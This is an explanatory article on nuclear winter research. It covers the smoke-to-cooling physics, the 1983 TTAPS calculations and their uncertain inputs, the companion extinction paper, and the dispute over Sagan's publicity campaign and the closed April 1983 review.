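# Nuclear winter research, its 1983 publicity campaign and the dispute over its credibility

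## What nuclear winter is and how the idea arose

Nuclear winter is the severe, lasting cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Five American scientists publicized the idea through a planned campaign in the autumn of 1983, some weeks before their paper appeared in *Science*. They had calculated that a large war could keep much of the Northern Hemisphere below freezing for months, even in summer. Within three years, other climate modellers had found a milder and shorter cooling, which came to be called "nuclear autumn", and critics were accusing the five, above all the astronomer Carl Sagan, of letting politics into their science. Both disputes continue. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a literature review for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, concludes that nuclear winter may be the gravest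 consequence of nuclear war and that the science remains full of uncertainties. It lists the mixing of science and politics as one reason interest faded.

The dispute is about whether the claim was right and whether the scientists made it public in the right way, given that most people heard it before they could read a paper that independent experts had reviewed for a journal. These are separate questions, since a sound forecast can be badly publicised, but in practice people treated them as one. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, people's feelings about Sagan affected how they assessed the calculation.

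### From explosion to failed harvest

The chain of events begins with how many warheads explode, how powerful they are, where they explode and at what height. Explosive power, or yield, is usually measured in megatons. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is a thousandth of that. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), an essay in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, gives the Hiroshima bomb a yield of 12 kilotons and a typical thermonuclear weapon about 500. *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), published the same autumn in the Sunday magazine *Parade*, gives 2 megatons as more or less typical for a strategic warhead. The smaller number fits the arsenals better, since the *Foreign Affairs* essay counts 18,000 American and Soviet strategic warheads with a combined yield of 10,000 megatons, or a little over half a megaton each.

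The height of a nuclear burst determines what it sends into the air. A ground burst, such as one used to destroy a missile silo, throws up fine soil, more than 100,000 tons per megaton by Sagan's figure. An air burst over a city lights fires. How far they spread depends on the weather, the terrain and the fuel. Ruptured gas lines feed them, while rubble from collapsed buildings can smother them. In light winds and on flat ground, many fires may merge into a firestorm, in which a central column of hot air draws in wind from every side and nearly all the fuel inside burns.

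The smoke contains soot, also called black carbon, the dark part that absorbs sunlight. Researchers usually give its mass in teragrams (Tg), each a million tonnes. The amount that matters for the climate is a product of several estimates:

*soot reaching the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough*

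An error in any one factor changes the total by the same proportion, and errors in several factors multiply. If each of the five were twice the true value, the total would be 32 times too high. Modellers use "source term" to mean the amount, kind and height of the smoke they assume for a given war. Scouras and his co-authors found that some studies calculate it from specific targets, while others don't model the war or the fires and start from an amount of smoke taken from earlier work, which makes results hard to compare.

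How long smoke stays in the air depends on how high it is. The troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, is about 10 kilometres deep in middle latitudes and holds nearly all the weather, so rain washes smoke particles out of it within days. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, and according to Sagan, fine particles there take about a year to come down. A firestorm may push some soot directly into the stratosphere. Soot may also rise by self-lofting, in which the sun heats the dark particles, they warm the air around them, and the warm air carries them up.

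How dark the ground becomes depends on the layer's optical depth, τ. The fraction of direct sunlight that passes through is e^−τ, which is 37 percent at a depth of 1, about 5 percent at 3 and under 1 percent at 5. Less light gets through when the sun is low, because it crosses the layer at a slant and passes through more smoke. The type of particle also matters. Mineral dust scatters much of the light it intercepts, and a good part of that still reaches the ground, whereas soot absorbs it. Dust alone would therefore cool the Northern Hemisphere by only about one degree Celsius on average, according to a 1985 article in Physics Today. The far larger drops in the first nuclear winter calculations came from soot.

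The ground beneath the smoke keeps losing heat but receives little. The surface cools while the air above it warms, and this layering is stable, so it suppresses the mixing and rain that would otherwise clean the lower atmosphere. Land cools much faster than the sea, so the interiors of continents get the coldest. Crops then fail from frost, lack of light or a shorter growing season, and people far from any explosion go hungry.

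Nobody has observed a nuclear winter. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded hundreds of megatons in the open air before the test ban treaty of 1963, and nobody detected any effect on the climate. Sagan argued that this was because the tests took place one at a time over many years, above desert, atolls and tundra, and set no fires. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means that the tests offer no evidence for the theory.

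### Dust, ozone and smoke

The worry that nuclear bombs could change the climate is almost as old as the hydrogen bomb. The historian Spencer Weart traces this worry in *Wintry Doom* (2022), part of the American Institute of Physics's history of climate science. A 1956 US Weather Bureau study, which the bureau did not publicise, described it as conceivable that dust in the stratosphere could start an ice age. Most experts thought the danger small. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel compared the dust and smoke of a nuclear war with those of a large volcanic eruption and concluded that the effects "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability", though it did not rule out something more dramatic. A few scientists objected that the panel had dismissed the firestorms.

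The 1975 panel was more concerned about ozone, the gas that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. A nuclear fireball heats air until its nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide, and nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The panel estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would remove 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere, with a recovery time of about three years.

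Meanwhile, planetary scientists were learning how dust affects an atmosphere. When the American spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars in late 1971, a dust storm covered the whole planet. Sagan and his colleagues saw that the upper air was warm and the ground unusually cold, and that both returned to normal as the dust settled. Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon then applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth and calculated a cooling of a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that dust from an asteroid impact had darkened the Earth and killed the dinosaurs. Richard Turco and others working on that problem built a computer model of a haze-filled atmosphere, and it occurred to them that a nuclear war might raise comparable dust.

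Smoke entered the calculations almost by accident. In the autumn of 1981 *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, invited the Dutch atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the atmosphere after a nuclear war. Crutzen, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Mainz, West Germany. He brought in John Birks, a University of Colorado chemist on sabbatical there. According to *A Tribute to Paul Crutzen (1933–2021)* (Fishman, Birks and colleagues, 2023), the two men meant only to update the ozone estimates, but when Crutzen ran his model with the war that *Ambio* had specified, the ozone layer survived. Arsenals had moved to smaller warheads, and the fireball from an explosion of less than a megaton leaves its nitric oxide mostly in the troposphere, where it creates ozone as an ingredient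 of smog.

So Crutzen and Birks asked how bad the smog would be. Smog needs sunlight and hydrocarbons, which forest fires supply. The literature on forest fires emphasised smoke, and they realised they would have to account for the sunlight it blocked. Birks co-wrote this account, so it is first-hand, but it was written forty years later. Weart's version is compatible with it but gives more weight to Crutzen's then-recent fieldwork on burning forests in Brazil and to Crutzen's doubts about the 1975 panel.

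Crutzen and Birks published "The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon" in June 1982 (reprinted in Crutzen and Brauch, 2016, *Paul J. Crutzen*). They assumed that one million square kilometres of forest would burn, roughly the combined area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden. That much forest holds about 22 billion tonnes of dry matter. A typical wildfire burns a quarter of it, and each tonne burned gives off 75 kilograms of particles, which gives about 400 million tonnes of smoke. A second estimate, from American wildfire statistics, gave half as much, so they used a range of 200 to 400 million tonnes.

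They assumed that the fires would last two months and that each particle would stay in the air for five to ten days, so between a twelfth and a sixth of the smoke would be aloft at any time. Spread over half the Northern Hemisphere, that is 0.1 to 0.5 grams above each square metre of ground. Using others' measurements of how strongly smoke absorbs and scatters light, they concluded that sunlight at noon in summer would fall by a factor of between 2 and 150. Those factors correspond to optical depths of about 0.7 and 5 along the path of the light.

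The range is very wide, and Crutzen and Birks acknowledged that much of it was supposition. They called the burned area a working hypothesis and thought it too low. Only about a quarter of forest smoke is soot, and the rest is mostly tar and ash. They left out city and industrial fires because they lacked the information to treat them quantitatively, although they said these might be "enormously important". Two years later, in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984) included the fuels in cities and industrial centres as well as in the countryside, and estimated that the fires would produce more than 100 million tonnes of black smoke.

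The 1982 article by Crutzen and Birks gave no temperature estimate. They expected important changes in land temperatures and winds, but wrote that little could be said with confidence about climate, and noted that the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had affected global temperatures for only a few years. Weart's summary, in which Crutzen foresaw a "frozen twilight", is therefore only partly right, because the article predicted darkness but not freezing. It also predicted famine, since weeks of darkness in the growing season would almost wipe out farming in the Northern Hemisphere. Crutzen and Birks raised self-lofting too, as a speculation for others to test with better models. They thanked nineteen colleagues for reading drafts, including the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who later helped to revise the predicted nuclear winter to a milder "nuclear autumn".

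Sagan's group was already studying the dust a nuclear war would raise, and he credited Crutzen and Birks with spurring the work on. In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) added dust and smoke, including smoke from burning cities, to models they had built for volcanic eruptions. This gave the first estimate of how cold it would get after a nuclear war.

### The politics of 1983 and the five authors

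The temperature estimate came at a tense time between the United States and the Soviet Union. Together they held close to 50,000 nuclear weapons, and new missiles were going into both Eastern and Western Europe, which had prompted the *Ambio* study. The American nuclear freeze movement was campaigning for both countries to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan was expanding the American arsenal, and in March 1983 he proposed a defence against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Some officials in his administration believed that a nuclear war was winnable, or at least survivable.

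If the smoke from a successful first strike could cause a nuclear winter that ruined the attacker's own harvests, striking first made no sense even against an enemy who never fired back. If a modest number of burning cities was enough to cause one, a missile shield that let through a small share of the warheads would not protect anyone. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time. He also wrote that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims, and his critics later held him to that standard.

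The five were Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, whose surname initials gave the paper its short name, TTAPS. None of them designed weapons. Turco, an atmospheric scientist at R&D Associates, a company in Marina del Rey, California, had long studied the effects of nuclear explosions. He coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. Ackerman was a meteorologist; Toon and Pollack, both former students of Sagan, studied the atmospheres of planets. Sagan was professor of astronomy at Cornell University and by far the best known of the five, through a Pulitzer Prize and the television series *Cosmos*.

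Despite his fame, Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the research, though he knew it intimately, according to the planetary scientist David Grinspoon, who trained under Pollack and whose father was a close friend of Sagan's. The group needed Sagan's help with NASA, which depended on the administration for its money. Clarence Syvertson, the director of Ames, was afraid of antagonising the administration. According to Smithsonian magazine, which drew on Keay Davidson's biography of Sagan, Pollack telephoned Sagan, who persuaded Syvertson to drop his objections.

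## The 1983 calculation and what it claimed

TTAPS linked three computer models, according to NASA's record of the paper. One described the war and the smoke and dust it would raise, another tracked the particles as they spread and fell, and the third calculated air and ground temperatures. The group had tested the method only in its work on volcanoes, where the cooling was a fraction of a degree. For a nuclear war, it calculated a cooling of tens of degrees, far more than any it could check the method against.

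### The wars

The authors ran several dozen wars and varied the uncertain inputs. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan published five of them:

| Case | Yield (megatons) | Explosions | Yield on cities and industry | Fires and dust assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20% | Fires in cities, suburbs and forests; dust from ground bursts |
| 11. Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0% | No smoke; 25,000 tons of fine dust per megaton |
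| 14. Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | Fires in city centres; no dust |
| 16. Military targets only, "severe" | 5,000 | 700 | 0% | No smoke; 150,000 tons of fine dust per megaton |
| 17. All targets, "severe" | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15% | Fires in city centres; 150,000 tons of fine dust per megaton |

The authors' "nominal" cases used the values they thought most probable, and their "severe" cases used more damaging values that they still considered plausible. The baseline war used a little over a third of the arsenals, which Sagan counted at 13,000 megatons. He defended the war's size by arguing that a small nuclear war would almost certainly escalate, a view he said most military planners shared. That is a judgement about how governments and commanders would behave, which atmospheric science cannot test.

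### From fire to smoke

TTAPS calculated the smoke by multiplying the kinds of factors already described, with a deduction for smoke that rain washes out at once. Barbara Levi and Tony Rothman, who reviewed the calculation for *Physics Today* in 1985, set out the baseline inputs:

| | City centres | Rest of the cities | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 12,000 | 228,000 | 500,000 |
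| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 100 | 15 | 5 |
| Fuel that becomes fine smoke | 2.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Smoke left after immediate rain | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Smoke (Tg) | 14 | 115 | 81 |

In the rest of the cities, for example, 228,000 square kilometres at 15 kilograms per square metre is 3,420 Tg of fuel. Of that, 4.5 percent becomes smoke, or 154 Tg, and rain removes a quarter of it. The three columns add up to 210 Tg. TTAPS got about 225 Tg because they also counted long-smouldering fires.

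The burned areas were the weakest inputs. To burn 240,000 square kilometres of city, the attackers would have to spread 1,000 megatons evenly over almost every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries. Levi and Rothman thought this conceivable but very improbable, because real war plans assign many warheads to the same place, perhaps 60 to Moscow alone. If four warheads overlapped on average, the burned city area would fall to 60,000 square kilometres. The forest figure was a rough estimate. One detailed study estimated that a 4,100-megaton attack on targets outside cities would burn at most 70,000 square kilometres of forest, even in the driest season.

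To estimate how much fuel cities contained, researchers combined a few surveys of what American buildings contain with assumptions about building height and spacing. They had little information about Soviet cities. TTAPS assumed that firestorms would consume everything in the inner 5 percent of each city and that fires elsewhere would burn half the fuel.

Estimates of the share of fuel that becomes smoke came from laboratory fires and from forest plots that foresters had burned on purpose. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body that reviewed the subject in the mid-1980s, pointed out that nobody had measured smoke from fires as large and intense as those a nuclear war would light, so estimates had to be extrapolated from much smaller ones. SCOPE's *Sources and Properties of Smoke and Dust* noted that quantitative records of the wartime city fires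 are also largely lacking. Black rain fell at Hiroshima, but TTAPS could not tell from that alone what share of the soot the rain had removed.

Levi and Rothman gave each input a range, treated all values within it as equally likely, and got a total between 4 and 318 Tg. The TTAPS figure is above the midpoint of about 160 Tg but well within the range. A total at the low end would have little effect on the climate.

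In March 1984 an Air Force laboratory asked researchers at four centres about the early calculations, and it judged TTAPS more favourably. Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988), in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, quote its conclusion that the modellers had been "very responsible" and had chosen median values wherever they had to estimate, so that one could argue for higher or lower ones. The laboratory consulted Toon, among others, so this is partly the field's opinion of itself. It is still useful evidence that colleagues at the time did not think TTAPS had picked extreme inputs.

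The 225 Tg includes all kinds of smoke. In their 1990 review, *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues explained that they had assumed 10 to 20 percent of it was soot, or roughly 20 to 45 Tg. That range is comparable with later studies that count only soot. By 1990 the five had lowered their estimates of fuel and of removal by rain, and raised their estimate of the soot produced per tonne burned. They judged that these changes largely cancelled out.

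### From smoke to darkness

Smoke high in the atmosphere cools the ground more than the same smoke near the surface. Levi and Rothman illustrated this with a deliberately crude model in which the Earth's surface is at 30 °C without smoke. A black smoke layer above the greenhouse gases lowers the surface temperature to −39 °C. A layer below the gases lowers it only to 9 °C, because the gases still trap heat and send some back down.

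TTAPS assumed that most of the smoke would be in the middle of the troposphere, with its centre of mass roughly 4 to 6 kilometres up. They had no measurements of plumes from burning modern cities to base this on, but defended the choice in their 1990 review. The cooling also depended on how the smoke was spread around that height. In a separate one-dimensional study, smoke spread evenly from the ground to 10 kilometres cooled the surface by 32 °C, while smoke that thinned out with height cooled it by 22 °C.

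They also assumed that the smoke covered the whole Northern Hemisphere evenly from the start, although they expected it to take one or two weeks to circle the Earth. The same amount of smoke blocks more light when it is spread evenly. If all the smoke sat over half the hemisphere at an optical depth of 3.2, the covered half would receive 4 percent of the sunlight and the clear half all of it, an average of 52 percent. Spread evenly, the same smoke would have an optical depth of 1.6 and let through 20 percent.

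The optical depth itself comes from a short formula:

*τ = kM / A*

Here M is the mass of smoke, A is the area it covers, and k is how much light each gram intercepts, in square metres per gram. Spreading 2 × 10¹⁴ grams of smoke (200 Tg, close to the baseline) over the Northern Hemisphere's 2.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres puts 0.8 grams above each square metre. Levi and Rothman list a k of 2 for the TTAPS smoke, counting only the light it absorbs, which gives a τ of 1.6. With the sun overhead, 20 percent of the light would get through. Half as much smoke would let through 45 percent.

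Laboratory values for absorption run up to about 5. With k = 5, the same smoke has a depth of 4 and passes about 2 percent of the light, roughly a tenth of what it passes at the TTAPS depth of 1.6. Half as much smoke would pass about 14 percent. When the sun is 60 degrees from the vertical, light crosses twice as much smoke, so the TTAPS depth of 1.6 acts like 3.2 and passes 4 percent. This is close to the average light levels of a few percent of normal that Turco, Toon and colleagues reported for many of the wars they modeled.

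These figures leave out scattering. Smoke scatters light as well as absorbing it, which weakens the direct beam further, but some of the scattered light still reaches the ground. Under such a layer, the sky would be evenly dim and the sun faint or invisible.

### From darkness to cold

The last model was one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air with height but no latitude or longitude. It calculated how sunlight, infrared radiation and rising air would determine the temperature at each level. Soot blocks visible light but lets most of the ground's infrared heat escape to space, the reverse of the greenhouse effect.

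In the baseline war, land temperature fell by about 30 °C in the first 20 days, and by about 35 °C at most. The normal global average is 15 °C, so the land cooled to about −15 to −20 °C. For many wars of several thousand megatons, TTAPS gave a range of −15 to −25 °C, with land staying below freezing for months. In the curves that Sagan printed, the land had still not returned to normal when the calculation stopped at 300 days.

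The results varied widely among the modelled wars. Dust alone cooled the land by at most 7 °C and by about 3 °C on average over the first year, and the cooling lasted because the dust was in the stratosphere. In the 10,000-megaton "severe" war, daylight fell to about 0.1 percent of normal, too little for photosynthesis.

These temperatures are for a planet without oceans. The sea stores so much heat that Sagan expected it to cool by a few degrees at most, and winds off the sea would warm the land. TTAPS ran the model again with a water surface and estimated that real cooling would be about 30 percent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 percent smaller near coasts. This reduces a drop of 35 °C to roughly 25 °C inland and 10 °C on the coast. In 1990 TTAPS described its 1983 projection as an average land cooling of 10 to 25 °C, the corrected range, with a maximum of 30 to 35 °C in continental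 interiors.

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan acknowledged the correction, reporting a preliminary estimate that moving air would reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, from 40 °C in the model to 30 °C. He left this correction out of the rest of the essay "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out the possibility that smoke would stay up for longer than the model allowed, which could have offset some of the correction. The safety margin made sense for the essay's policy argument, but it biased the forecast.

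### The 100-megaton war

People were most surprised by the finding that burning city centres with 100 megatons, 2 percent of the baseline yield, would cool the land almost as sharply as the full war. Cooling depends on the amount of smoke rather than the yield, and the smaller war produced about 60 percent as much smoke as the baseline. Its 1,000 explosions of 100 kilotons each all took place above the areas with the most to burn, while four-fifths of the baseline yield went to military targets.

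The targeting explains only part of it, because TTAPS also changed the inputs. According to Levi and Rothman, they doubled the fuel per square metre in city centres, doubled the share of each city that counted as centre, and more than doubled the share of the fuel that ended up as lasting smoke. The last change in effect assumed that the fires would burn less completely, and so produce more smoke, and that rain would remove less of it. Together the changes raised the smoke from city centres nearly tenfold, from 14 Tg in the baseline to about 135 Tg.

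Sagan's notes on the two cases show only one of these changes, a rise from 1.1 to 3.3 percent in the share of fuel that becomes lasting smoke. They list the same amount of fuel burned per square metre for both. The change in inputs was within the range that TTAPS considered plausible, but the two wars therefore differ in more than size and targets. Running the small war with the baseline's assumptions about city centres would have produced far less smoke.

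Once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, adding more blocks little extra. With a k of 5, the full amount of smoke in the worked example stops 98 percent of the direct light from an overhead sun, and 60 percent of that amount still stops 91 percent. But the cold was shorter in the small war, which raised no dust. The temperature returned to within a degree of normal in less than 300 days.

Calling the 100-megaton case a small war is misleading, because Sagan described it as the burning of the centres of 100 major cities in NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Levi and Rothman calculated that the burned area equalled a tenth of the urban area of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. So little explosive could make so much smoke only if all of it fell on city centres, which a government would have to target deliberately. TTAPS wrote that the yield needed for major climatic effects "may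 be very low", and the 100-megaton case became the main support for Sagan's threshold claim.

### What the authors said they did not know

TTAPS called their results "necessarily imprecise" because the possible wars differed so much and the physical inputs were uncertain, but said the most probable effects were still serious. They also argued that effects this large needed more research, according to Burr (2024) in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*, a collection of declassified documents. Most of the quantities in the calculation were still open questions: how much smoke a war would make, how high it would rise, how long it would stay up, and how long the climate would take to recover.

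Besides the oceans, the model lacked seasons and winds. Without winds, it could not show smoke leaving the war zone or crossing the equator, or warm sea air moving over the land. TTAPS therefore wrote only that strong heating of the smoke "may greatly accelerate" its transport to the Southern Hemisphere. Sagan also relied on other calculations of how the circulation would change. His essay dropped the "may" and stated that fine particles would cross the equator in weeks and bring the cold and the dark with them.

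TTAPS used sunlight averaged over the year, so their model had no seasons. They nevertheless wrote that the 100-megaton attack could freeze the land for months "even in summer". The model can't show that directly, so the claim needs a further argument based on the size of the temperature drop and the normal summer temperature.

The model assumed normal rain throughout the troposphere. If the smoke suppressed that rain, as the researchers expected, the smoke would stay up longer and the cold would last longer. Assuming normal rain would therefore make the predicted cold too brief, while leaving out the oceans made it too severe, and no model in 1983 could calculate the net effect.

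In August 1983 scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, finished their own internal study of a 5,300-megaton war with about 6,300 warheads. They had seen Crutzen and Birks's article, and the TTAPS draft was already circulating. Burr reports that they expected sunlight at the ground in the Northern Hemisphere to fall by 90 percent or more. They estimated that northern land would cool by 5 to 10 °C on average, and possibly by up to 30 °C in mid-continent. Their average cooling was smaller than that of TTAPS, although they assumed 13,000 Tg of burning fuel, nearly twice the total of the TTAPS baseline inputs.

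The Livermore scientists described the two results as in "qualitative accord", which is fair, since both found severe darkness and strong cooling inland. But this agreement does not confirm the TTAPS temperatures. Like TTAPS, the Livermore scientists had to assume that the smoke did not disturb the atmosphere. They admitted that this was clearly wrong, but they had no computer model that could do better.

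### The companion paper on life after the war

TTAPS ended their abstract with the cautious claim that cold, darkness and radioactivity, on top of the immediate destruction, "could pose a serious threat to human survivors and to other species". The claim about extinction comes from a second paper, "The Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War", which the biologist Paul Ehrlich, Mark Harwell, Peter Raven, Sagan, George Woodwell and 15 others wrote to accompany the first. The second paper grew out of an April 1983 meeting at which 40 biologists assessed the TTAPS results.

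The biologists assessed what could survive in the TTAPS climate, assuming perhaps two billion direct casualties. They expected most tropical plants and animals to go extinct, along with most land vertebrates of the northern temperate zone. Sagan summarised the wider argument that tropical species are used to steady temperatures and cannot survive sudden cold, and that about two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator. In the dark, plants use as much energy as they make, and the plankton that marine animals depend on for food die off.

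A cooling of 12 to 15 °C would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States. Fallout would add average doses of up to 50 rads from outside the body and probably as much again from food and water. When the sky cleared, the damaged ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light. A single acute dose of about 450 rads kills half of healthy adults who have good medical care, but the biologists were worried about the combined effect of all these stresses. Sagan wrote that nobody had experimental evidence about the combination, even from an aquarium.

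The biologists wrote that the combined effects suggested that "eventually there might be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere". They also wrote that almost any realistic nuclear war between the superpowers was likely to change the environment enough to cause a mass extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. In that event, "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded". Sagan quoted both conclusions while the paper was in press.

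The final clause is weak, since it means only that extinction cannot be ruled out. The sentence before it contains a much stronger claim, that a mass extinction is likely in nearly every realistic case. That claim depends on the TTAPS climate being roughly right. If the cooling were a third of what TTAPS calculated, many of the biological effects would shrink, although the harvests might still fail.

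Sagan made the possibility of extinction central to his case. He calculated that if the population stayed constant and humanity lasted about ten million years, as long as a typical successful species, some 500 trillion people were yet to be born. By that measure, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. He gave no estimate of its probability and conceded that nobody could know the worst would happen, but he thought it wise to consider it, "especially when its probability is not extremely small".

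## The record of the 1983 review and publicity campaign

TTAPS showed their results to an invited group of scientists in April 1983, announced them to the public at the end of October, and published them in *Science* on 23 December. Critics have said that TTAPS publicized the results before peer review, in which independent experts chosen by a journal examine a paper. The charge is only partly right. Judging it depends on who saw the paper, when, and what they said, and most of the evidence comes from Sagan or his opponents.

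### The backers and the agency

The fullest account of how the campaign began comes from an opponent, Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, who interviewed some of the scientists involved and wrote about them in the Wall Street Journal. According to Seitz (1986), in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Russell Peterson, president of the Audubon Society, sent the *Ambio* issue with Crutzen and Birks's article to Robert Scrivner of the Rockefeller Family Fund. Scrivner then brought together foundations and scientific groups that favoured disarmament. Sagan assembled a scientific advisory board that drew heavily on organisations such as the Union of Concerned Scientists and Physicians for Social Responsibility. The organisers recruited about two dozen foundations and more than 100 scientists.

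Seitz offered this as evidence that the project was political from the start. It does show that the publicity was political, but it is weaker evidence about the calculation. Sagan's group had begun that work in 1981, before the *Ambio* issue appeared, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a University of Chicago master's thesis that relies on the historian William Knoblauch.

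The organisers hired the public relations agency Porter & Novelli Associates, now Porter Novelli. Seitz wrote that the agency received an $80,000 retainer before the April review began. *Reason* magazine's *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (1985), also by a critic, dates the hiring to April 1983 and gives a final cost of $100,000. The larger figure came from the agency's chairman, Jack Porter, in an interview with *Science Writers*, published by the American science writers' association. Martin's study of the dispute, *Nuclear winter: science and politics* (1988), gives only a minimum of "many tens of thousands of dollars".

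The figures are compatible if the $80,000 was a first payment and the $100,000 the total. Porter's figure is better supported, since he was in a position to know the bills and was speaking openly to people in his own trade. No other account confirms the $80,000. Seitz also claimed that the organisers spent more on video and advertising in the 1984 fiscal year than on the science. He gave no amounts, and the comparison would depend on whether the salaries of the three authors, out of five, who worked at a NASA laboratory count as spending on the science.

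If Seitz is right about the retainer, its date matters more than its amount, because the organisers had committed themselves to a publicity campaign before they knew what the reviewers would say. A large conference takes months to arrange, and they could still have cancelled it after a bad review. But they would have lost the money and disappointed their backers, so they had a reason to hope for a good review.

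### The closed meeting in April

The review took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April 1983, with almost 100 scientists attending, according to Sagan in *Foreign Affairs*. They included at least one Soviet scientist and the 40 biologists who assessed how the climate predicted in the TTAPS study would affect living things. The organisers kept the press out, saying they wanted to avoid sensationalism and premature disclosure.

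Accounts of the meeting disagree. Sagan wrote that "a large number of scientists" had endorsed the essential conclusions. In *Parade*, he said that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had carefully scrutinised the results, and that only "points of detail" remained in dispute. But most of the participants Seitz interviewed did not describe the reception as cordial or the group as being in agreement. He quoted the MIT physicist Kosta Tsipis, who recalled a Soviet scientist telling the modellers, "You're playing with toys."

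That remark comes third-hand, from a critic writing three years later. The objection behind it, that such models could not describe a severely disturbed atmosphere, was sound. TTAPS could not calculate how the heated smoke would change the winds and rain, and neither could the Livermore scientists who worked on the same problem that summer.

The organisers taped the proceedings, and by Seitz's account Sagan repeatedly refused to release the transcript. Sagan also sent questionnaires to the participants, and Seitz says Sagan published about two dozen favourable quotations from the replies. Without the transcript or the full set of replies, nobody can say how many participants had serious doubts. Seitz's interviews don't show this either, because he also chose whom to quote.

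There is firmer evidence that outside comments changed the paper. Michael MacCracken, a Department of Energy physicist who also modelled the climate after a nuclear war, told Martin that the TTAPS draft used a baseline war of 10,000 megatons. After receiving comments, he said, the authors corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke density and cut the baseline to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted climate stayed the same.

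For the changes to cancel, the correction must have doubled the smoke from a given war. The authors could have kept the larger war and announced a worse result, but they chose a smaller one that other studies also used. A suspicious reader might still notice that the headline result stayed the same after a factor-of-two correction. Martin does not say whether the comments came at the Cambridge meeting or later, but somebody had checked the numbers closely enough to find the mistake.

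The biologists did not make the same change. According to Martin, Ehrlich and his co-authors used the 10,000-megaton "severe" war as their reference case because they thought decision-makers should know the consequences of the wars most likely to have long-term effects. The two papers in the same issue of *Science* therefore had different reference cases, and the biologists' warnings about extinction were based on the more severe one.

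### Parade, Washington and Moscow

According to Powell, Sagan submitted the TTAPS paper to *Science* after the April meeting. By August the draft had reached Livermore. The public first heard of the results on Sunday 30 October, when *Parade*, a magazine distributed with newspapers across the country, ran Sagan's article. The cover showed a darkened Earth and the question of whether nuclear war would end the world.

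Estimates of the article's reach vary widely. Smithsonian magazine says more than 10 million Americans received the issue, Martin gives a circulation of 30 million, and Powell, following Knoblauch, gives 80 million readers. Martin's and Powell's figures are consistent if each copy had between two and three readers on average. By any of these counts, the readership was many times larger than that of a scientific journal.

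A box beside the article, headed "Something You Can Do", suggested writing to Reagan and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, and *Parade* promised to deliver the letters. Powell points out how small this remedy was compared with the danger Sagan had just described. The box also shows that Sagan wanted readers to put pressure on the two governments, since a summary of research would not normally include an appeal for protest letters.

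The Conference on the Long-Term Worldwide Biological Consequences of Nuclear War opened in Washington the next day and ran until 1 November. Porter & Novelli had promoted it, found artists to paint the nuclear winter and arranged a satellite link with Moscow. The agency also tried to get the subject on to Phil Donahue's television talk show. In his *Science Writers* interview, as reported by *Reason*, Porter said that the American invasion of Grenada a few days earlier had at first seemed to compete for coverage, but had turned out to help because the military restricted reporters there and they came home short of news.

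About 600 scientists and environmentalists attended, according to *Time*. Four Soviet scientists, including Evgeni Velikhov, vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, spoke by satellite and said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan thanked Velikhov and others for organising "independent confirmations". For the Soviet calculation, he cited an unpublished paper by V. V. Alexandrov and G. L. Stenchikov, who had simulated the winds in three dimensions and found that temperatures 40 days after the war had dropped by 15 to more than 40 °C over much of the globe. Sagan called their simulation "still very crude". Neither the American nor the Soviet results had been published in a paper when the Soviet scientists spoke.

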